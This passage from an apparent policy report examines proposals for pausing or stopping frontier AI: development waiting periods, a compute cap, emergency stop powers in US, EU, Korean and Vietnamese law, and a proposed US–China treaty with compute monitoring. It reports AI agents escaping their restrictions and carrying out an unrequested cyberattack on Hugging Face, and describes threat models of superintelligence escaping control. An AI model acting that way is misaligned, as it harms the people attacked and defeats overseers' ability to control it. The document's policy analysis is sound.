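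| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the weights last changed | Automating frontier research, or using the model's output to improve frontier models |

The starting point of the waiting period matters because developers often keep adjusting a model after they begin using it. If a company counted from an early version, it could wait two weeks and then use a later version that reviewers had barely seen. SB 27 deals with this by restarting the clock whenever the weights change. But a small safety fix would also restart the clock, so a developer in a hurry might delay the fix.

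The fingerprint in annawang's proposal, known as a hash, is a short code computed from the model's weights. Any change to the weights produces a different code, so an auditor can check, without keeping a copy of the weights, that the model in use is the one the developer filed.

A rule also has to define which models are new enough to wait. Under Anthropic's experiment, the company judges whether its own model advances the frontier. A developer could avoid a loosely written rule by making many small improvements, each insignificant compared with the previous model. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up until the developer had to wait again. annawang would also penalize developers that wrongly claimed an exemption.

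### Capability checkpoints

The fifth part of Amodei's outline would set levels of AI ability that a developer may not pass, in training or deployment, without matching gains in safety and security. The developer would stay at each checkpoint until it made the required improvements, rather than for a fixed period. That might take a week for a company with strong security and a year for a careless one.

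Checkpoints resemble the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks, but the law would set them. They share a weakness with those thresholds, since both depend on measuring a model's abilities reliably. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a general metric would make it easier to place checkpoints at regular intervals. It would be less useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs, because better text prediction doesn't directly show whether the model can break into a power company's computers.

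### The research cap in SB 27

SB 27 would also cap the percentage of computing power a developer could devote to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap and the lag would both start on 1 April 2027, but the bill as introduced doesn't specify the percentage or the length of the lag.

The cap and the lag apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only models above that threshold count as frontier models.

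Suppose legislators capped research at 30% of a developer's computing power. A developer using 60% for research would have to halve its research computing. It could return to the old amount by doubling its total computing power, as long as the rest went to customers or other permitted uses. Research could therefore keep growing under the cap, but its growth would depend on growth elsewhere in the business. A developer with many customers would find it easier to comply than one that mostly does research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, supports the bill but mentions that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, worries about fractional caps.

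Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, favour combining the two mechanisms because each works best at a different time. The cap would slow research at once. The lag would have more effect after AI had fully automated research, when access to the newest model would matter more. They think the bill might gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

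According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* (2026), the bill would give the state's Office of Emergency Services further powers in July 2027. The office could delay or limit the internal deployment of models that automate AI research, set limits on computing power and require that a minimum share of it go to reducing risk. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power.

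Lifland and colleagues worry most about the size limit. Methods improve so quickly that a new model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations may outperform the older, larger models that a company could use under a lag of several months. The company could then comply by doing its research with smaller models. It might also benefit from outside firms' research, because a startup could use a new model for AI research while the model's developer was still waiting to do so.

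Checks on the reports would be weak at first because independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator could not conduct its own audits, and developers could choose the counting method that made their research share look smallest. For each day of each violation, fines could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater.

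The dates may also be too late. Members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, expect AI to match a superhuman researcher in 2027, and one of them gives May as the median date. Yet an April start would be very fast for a law, since the legislature's session begins in earnest only on 4 January. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

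### How much a wait slows development

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long it takes to build a model. In the simplest case, a company needs its newest model's help throughout the building of the next one, so it can't start until the wait is over. The number of generations in a year is then:

365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

If a model takes 90 days to build, the company produces about four generations a year. A 90-day wait makes each cycle 180 days long, which cuts the number to two. The wait has a much greater effect when development is faster:

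| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast development became, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A wait that slows development only slightly today could limit it sharply if AI took over most of the research.

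But the simple case exaggerates the effect, because staff can continue their research during the wait using the previous AI model, which may be nearly as good. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI development might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

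Häggström makes a rougher estimate that is more generous to Anthropic. He assumes that all progress stops during each 14-day wait and that six more generations of models would bring AI that nobody could stop. Anthropic's experiment would then delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Both estimates depend on uncertain forecasts, but neither is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

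A short delay can still be useful for review. Even if superintelligence arrived only four months later, reviewers would have 60 days with each model before it could help build another. But they might fall behind, since the company could use an older model to build the next one while they were still examining the latest.

### Objections to waiting by the calendar

A fixed pause does not by itself show that a model is safe. Developers could spend 90 days running tests that the model passes easily, or do very little, and the pause would end on the same day. Some faults may appear only when people use a model for real work, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review. A rule that allowed only safety testing during the pause might delay their discovery.

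Supporters can reply that the wait is meant to give people time to collect evidence, not to replace it. Amodei combines the wait with compulsory testing by outsiders who could block a model. A fixed number of days is also easy to enforce. annawang considers making the wait last until the developer meets some condition, but someone would have to decide when that had happened, and a developer under commercial pressure might decide too soon. The reply is stronger for the full legal proposal than for Anthropic's experiment, because the company hasn't made the end of the 14 days depend on any test result.

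The exemption for safety work raises a different problem, because the same work can also improve capabilities. For example, staff might ask a new model to write a better tool for monitoring training runs. The tool could detect dangerous behaviour, but it could also find ordinary faults sooner and so speed up the development of more capable models. Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the company could classify this as safety work in good faith and still benefit from the faster development.

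Removing the exemption would keep the best model out of security work, which could leave weaknesses open for longer. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models did much of the finding. SB 27 is a better answer because it restricts how developers use a model's output, whatever the original purpose. It would allow the monitoring tool, but not its use to materially improve the training of frontier models. Lifland and colleagues like this definition but find it somewhat vague, and enforcing it would require records of where the model's output went.

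Critics also object that the proposals don't specify what developers must achieve before speeding up again. If reviewers found a serious fault on the thirteenth day of Anthropic's wait, the restriction would still expire the next day unless someone separately decided to extend it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

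Amodei would address the lack of exit criteria by letting an agency lengthen the wait and by blocking models at checkpoints until safety catches up. This structure is reasonable, but "matching gains" in safety could mean almost anything until someone defines them. Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer wait that its chief executive recommends for everyone, though it says it may extend the 14 days over time. Häggström thinks a company that believes it could help destroy the world should delay unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

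A law could keep a model out of capability research for at least 60 days and until reviewers had answered a published list of questions about it. The 60-day minimum would protect reviewers from being rushed, and the requirement for answers would prevent the restriction from expiring while a known fault remained. Whoever decided whether the answers were good enough would in practice have the power to stop the next model. Anthropic makes that decision under its present arrangement.

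## The view that a public authority must be able to order a stop

Supporters of a public stop power want an official to be able to halt a model whether or not its developer agrees. They want legislators to pass the law granting this power before anyone needs to use it.

The main argument for this view is about incentives. A developer keeps the profit from going ahead but would bear only part of the harm if something went wrong. Suppose a company would make an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of after three more months of safety work, and the early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than it has. Its own expected loss is at most 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion, so it gains by releasing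 early, even if everyone in the company is honest and careful.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has proposed a model law with emergency powers. The Center's Jason Green-Lowe argues in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff points to social media, where Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves and, in his view, failed. Representative Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself".

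Another argument is accountability. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults thought AI development should pause. Voters can remove a government that ignores them, but they can't remove a company's chief executive.

These arguments show that a developer shouldn't be the only judge, but a government might not judge well, since officials have interests of their own and usually know less about the model.

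Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed a public power to block models. He had previously favoured transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability has since shown what form they take. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and thinks they now need a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft.

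Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's deployment. The government could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

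The proposal covers deployment, so it would not by itself have let the government halt the training run that went wrong at OpenAI in September. Amodei expects that tougher measures may be needed later, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than an aeroplane.

### Why the law has to come first

A government that discovers a dangerous model and has no law for dealing with it can ask the company to cooperate or apply a law written for something else. The Commerce Department did the latter in June, when it used an export-control directive against two Anthropic models. In July, Hugging Face used its own defences to stop an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Perez observes that neither stop relied on a regime designed for AI.

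Improvised powers tend to leave out the rules that make a stop fair and useful, such as what evidence is enough, who hears an appeal and what the company must do to restart. Anthropic contested the June directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some legislators had earlier proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which did not pass but included a finding that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

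A lack of legal authority isn't always the obstacle, though. Perez also studied AI incidents in which the system could have been stopped but wasn't. For informational, economic and societal harms, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical. A new statute alone would therefore help least with the systems its supporters worry about most, so it would also have to require developers to build systems that people can stop.

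### What forty instruments require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. Many more documents mention stopping without making it binding. For example, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers switching off AI systems, but it is voluntary.

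The proportion depends on which forty documents Perez chose, so it does not measure how much of the world's AI law deals with stopping. A more useful result is that none of the instruments, including those with binding requirements, fully explains how people should coordinate an interruption, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

All three omissions could cause trouble. If several companies each run part of a system, one may cut off a component that the others need to shut down safely. A company that deletes a misbehaving model and its logs may remove the danger, but investigators can't find out what went wrong or check whether the next model has the same fault. And without conditions for restarting, a stop may last too long because nobody has the authority to end it, or end too soon because the company is losing money.

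Perez proposes a duty to keep an AI agent stoppable at every point where someone could halt it. Public authorities would have an emergency power over the infrastructure and could order a cloud company to cut off a system if its developer could not or would not act. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop depends on. Perez expects some stops to fail anyway and wants the law to require safeguards for when they do.

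### The EU's three kinds of stop

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives different powers to different people, and only one of those powers lets a public authority act on a frontier model.

Article 14 sets a design requirement for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This was more thoughtful than many later proposals, because it allows for the danger of an abrupt halt. But Perez points out that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle who may press the button and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

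Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the national supervisory authority. For instance, a hospital that found its AI triage tool overlooking heart attacks would have to stop using it without waiting for an order. The duty applies only to that hospital's own use, so other hospitals could continue until they had reason for concern or the authority intervened.

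Article 93 lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as Claude, ChatGPT's models and Gemini, to comply with their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article doesn't attach that test to withdrawal, which the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate". Although the article calls these requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

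The three provisions start on different dates. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start that day too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. EU legislators then negotiated over new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the Commission can already seek a model's withdrawal, but the stop button and the duty to suspend are not yet compulsory.

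The Commission's power leaves a serious gap in control over AI development. Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the European market, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory, and the Commission would have nothing to withdraw.

### Korea and Vietnam

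Korea has something closer to an emergency stop power. Perez notes that its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general technology law, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Heads of central government agencies can request one to prevent urgent harm to life or health, and the operator must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The trigger is clearer than the EU's but narrower, since theft of a model's weights might not put anyone in immediate danger. Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of the Act, so the minister must find a violation and cannot act on danger alone.

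Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, a serious incident obliges developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and allows the authorities to demand suspension, withdrawal or a new assessment. The law covers more kinds of harm than Korea's emergency shutdown, but these measures apply only after an incident. A reviewer who found a dangerous ability in testing would have less legal basis for seeking a stop.

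### Approval before release and orders afterwards

A law can require a developer to get permission before taking a step such as releasing a model, or let the developer proceed until an official orders it to stop. When nobody is sure whether a model is safe, an approval system keeps it unreleased until the developer shows that it is safe enough, while an emergency power leaves it in use until the government shows that it is dangerous.

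Of the two, only approval can control an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. It also gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence, because weak evidence means a longer wait. The drawback is that every developer waits, including those whose models are harmless, and an understaffed agency could delay useful products for months. The agency may also approve a model that later proves dangerous, as Anthropic did when it cleared Mythos Preview for internal use.

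An emergency order avoids most of that delay, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger and is still slow compared with software. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, an outside assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the government. The OpenAI agent that escaped its restrictions in September kept running for less than three hours. Officials could not have interrupted it under such a procedure, though they could have kept the company from starting another run the next day.

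A regulator therefore needs both powers to control irreversible steps and to respond to what people learn later. Legislators could place the gate before internal deployment instead of public release. This would catch some problems earlier but involve government in the company's daily research.

### What the United States has now

US federal law has neither power in a form designed for AI. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in early June 2026, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but doesn't specify who may halt one. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm Jones Walker, officials had earlier suggested an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, but the order's text all but rules this out. The important provisions on frontier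 models all depend on developers' consent. The order does tell the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the harm.

The government has asked for more than the order requires. In June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under voluntary agreements, though it protested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that wants the government's goodwill may find such requests hard to refuse, but it has no statutory test to meet and no clear decision to appeal.

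California came close to a stop law in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of the copies of the model they controlled. The bill would also have required them to test their models and put safeguards in place, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out large models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. SB 27 would return to direct control by letting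 a state agency delay some internal deployments.

### The bills before Congress

Earlier federal bills focused on testing before deployment. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The Hugging Face breach turned attention to emergency powers. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

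| Measure | Who may stop what | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,409 | Creates no power to stop a model | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Developers must be able to shut down their own models and training; the attorney general may seek a court order | Breach of the law, including release despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
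| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security may order a company to shut down a model | Certain emergencies, for systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm" | Introduced in July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict development, internal use or deployment (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July, since revised; not law |
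| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator may withhold approval for a release | No approval yet; the developer has to obtain it | Newly introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt | Unacceptable danger for a release; serious and immediate danger for a halt | Discussion draft |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a means of shutting their models down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The difficult part is deciding when the government could use these powers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* says the bill covers systems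 that the Department of Homeland Security deems capable of catastrophic harm. Several models already on sale might always meet that description, so the safeguard would lie in how strictly the law defined an emergency.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most carefully worked-out emergency power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes two kinds of order that the commerce secretary could issue. A provisional order would require a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

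The secretary would have to give reasons for every order and conditions for lifting it, and to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. This deals with resumption, one of the gaps in Perez's survey. The summary includes no rule on the sequence for shutting down parts of a system, and no duty to preserve evidence during a halt. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate breach would be a crime.

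The trigger depends on two definitions in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon in ways not publicly available, acting without meaningful human oversight in what amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

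In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, so their conduct would qualify under these definitions. The secretary would still have to find a material risk of a much larger disaster, and one break-in at a software company might not be enough. But the bill requires only a present risk, not an imminent disaster, so a secretary could argue that an agent able to attack one company posed a present risk to a power grid. A court might have to decide the limits of that argument.

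The same bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised orders, although officials could still issue them by citing another reason, such as espionage.

The bill's outside assessors would be "independent verification organizations" that the government licenses. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The secretary could also issue an emergency order to a smaller frontier developer, but would have to learn of the danger from an incident report or some other source.

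Congress moved quickly at first. The FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after the first discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*), with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

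One obstacle has been whether federal law should override state law. Policy Gradients explains that the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft paired a power to block unsafe models with a similar override. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in place. A state could then stop a model that the federal government allows, which supporters see as a second safeguard and developers may see as an extra veto.

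Hashim and colleagues compare the three current proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing system for releases. Both rely on independent organisations for evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act, by Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Klaassen and Frazier point to a further-reaching bill by Senator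 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

The SAFE AI Act combines approval with emergency orders, which is the stronger design. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without having the embedded evaluators meant to provide the evidence. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on 2 December, so Congress has had little time to consider it. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

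### Limits in US law

Even a popular stop power could fail in court. A US agency can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given it, and the Supreme Court has enforced this limit in emergencies. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An official who used an old, general law to halt a leading AI company's main product would be open to challenge on all these grounds. Passing a statute that explicitly granted the power before an emergency would remove most of this legal risk.

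Administrative law also limits how officials use the powers they have. Courts can normally set aside a decision that is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from this review, so a developer facing one has less protection than it would have under the FRONTIER Act.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but there are exceptions for urgent danger. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine immediately when they found an imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order works much the same way and would probably survive a similar challenge. An order with no end date and no hearing would be much harder to defend.

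Free speech is the least settled question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to express ideas. If publishing a model's weights is also speech, requiring approval first would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction US courts distrust most. The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech, but *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires the censor to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A licensing law that made the developer prove its model safe and set no deadline for the agency would conflict with those requirements.

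The government could reply that weights are mainly a working part of a machine. Few people could read any ideas in billions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. By that reasoning, an order based on a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in its answers. Amodei's list of four dangers would also help, since it would give officials less room to punish a company for its politics.

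The same distinction applies to restrictions on research. Running thousands of chips to train a model looks more like operating a laboratory than writing a paper, and the U.S. government already controls who may work with dangerous pathogens. Halting a training run would probably be easier to justify than banning publication of the method behind it. But a developer in another country could use the published method to carry out the same run where the U.S. government has no power to order a stop.

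## The view that governments need the means to halt AI development worldwide

A national government can stop companies in its own territory from developing AI, but their rivals abroad can carry on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore want states to be able to stop frontier AI development everywhere at once. They think that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape human control and cause human extinction, whichever country built it.

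In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the level at which the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. A halt by one country would therefore delay the danger somewhat without removing it.

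### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI activity worldwide, and "halt" for using it. They mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to Halt". They think even people who doubt AI will escape control should want this option, because the monitoring it requires would also help governments deal with terrorism and threats to international stability.

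Some people ask only for the ability to halt AI development. Windows Central reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. Anthropic made a similar call in June for an option to slow or pause. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an actual halt. PauseAI (2024) urged individual countries to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 right away, and wanted a global pause because it believed no country would hold back alone for long. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI admits that the mechanism for a pause doesn't exist yet, but doesn't think it is too early to pause.

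Barnett and Scher want governments to first build the means to halt AI development, but they also expect the world to need a halt lasting years or even decades. One of their arguments supports using that capacity as well as building it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake early because nobody can see the edge. If nobody can tell which model will be the first dangerous one, governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. An unnecessary halt would also do harm, and Barnett and Scher leave how to balance these two risks as a question for research.

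### The proposed US–China agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. The US and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto, and a technical body would carry out the daily work. The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
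| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods on an approved list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban on new models would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it. The technical body could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour, and it would decide when the run could restart.

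These limits can work only if the monitors know where the chips are. The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Under realistic but optimistic conditions, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they need to reach each limit is:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

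10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could train a small model, but would need great patience to train a banned one. Larger clusters are more urgent, and Scher and colleagues propose finding those first:

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for starting to monitor it |
|---|---|---|
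| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each target falls at about the time the owner could finish a banned run. The treaty's main text is stricter than this timetable and gives states only 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility. The slower timetable looks more realistic because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

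Large data centres are much easier to find. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre. For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians.

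Monitors would then need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also connect groups of chips with slow cables to hinder large training runs, in which chips must constantly exchange updates. Chips running a finished model need to communicate much less. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

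Under the treaty, the US and China would not need to trust each other or the technical body. Both would receive everything the body learned and keep using their own satellites and spies. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would need consensus to order such an inspection, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious.

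### Why the treaty restricts research

Better methods reduce the amount of computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls to a third every year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

That is barely above the limit for training without approval. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

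A ban on publishing AI methods would have some precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case over an article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI publication ban would raise the same free-speech problem.

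To check compliance with the research ban, states would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention, and Scher calls the ban one of the plan's weak points.

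### Stages, enforcement and an end to the halt

An appendix to the treaty sketches six stages, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

1. The US and China declare some uses of AI off limits, including a first cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports every year and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
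4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

The treaty has no end date. Its restrictions might be lifted once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed on which methods worked. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project.

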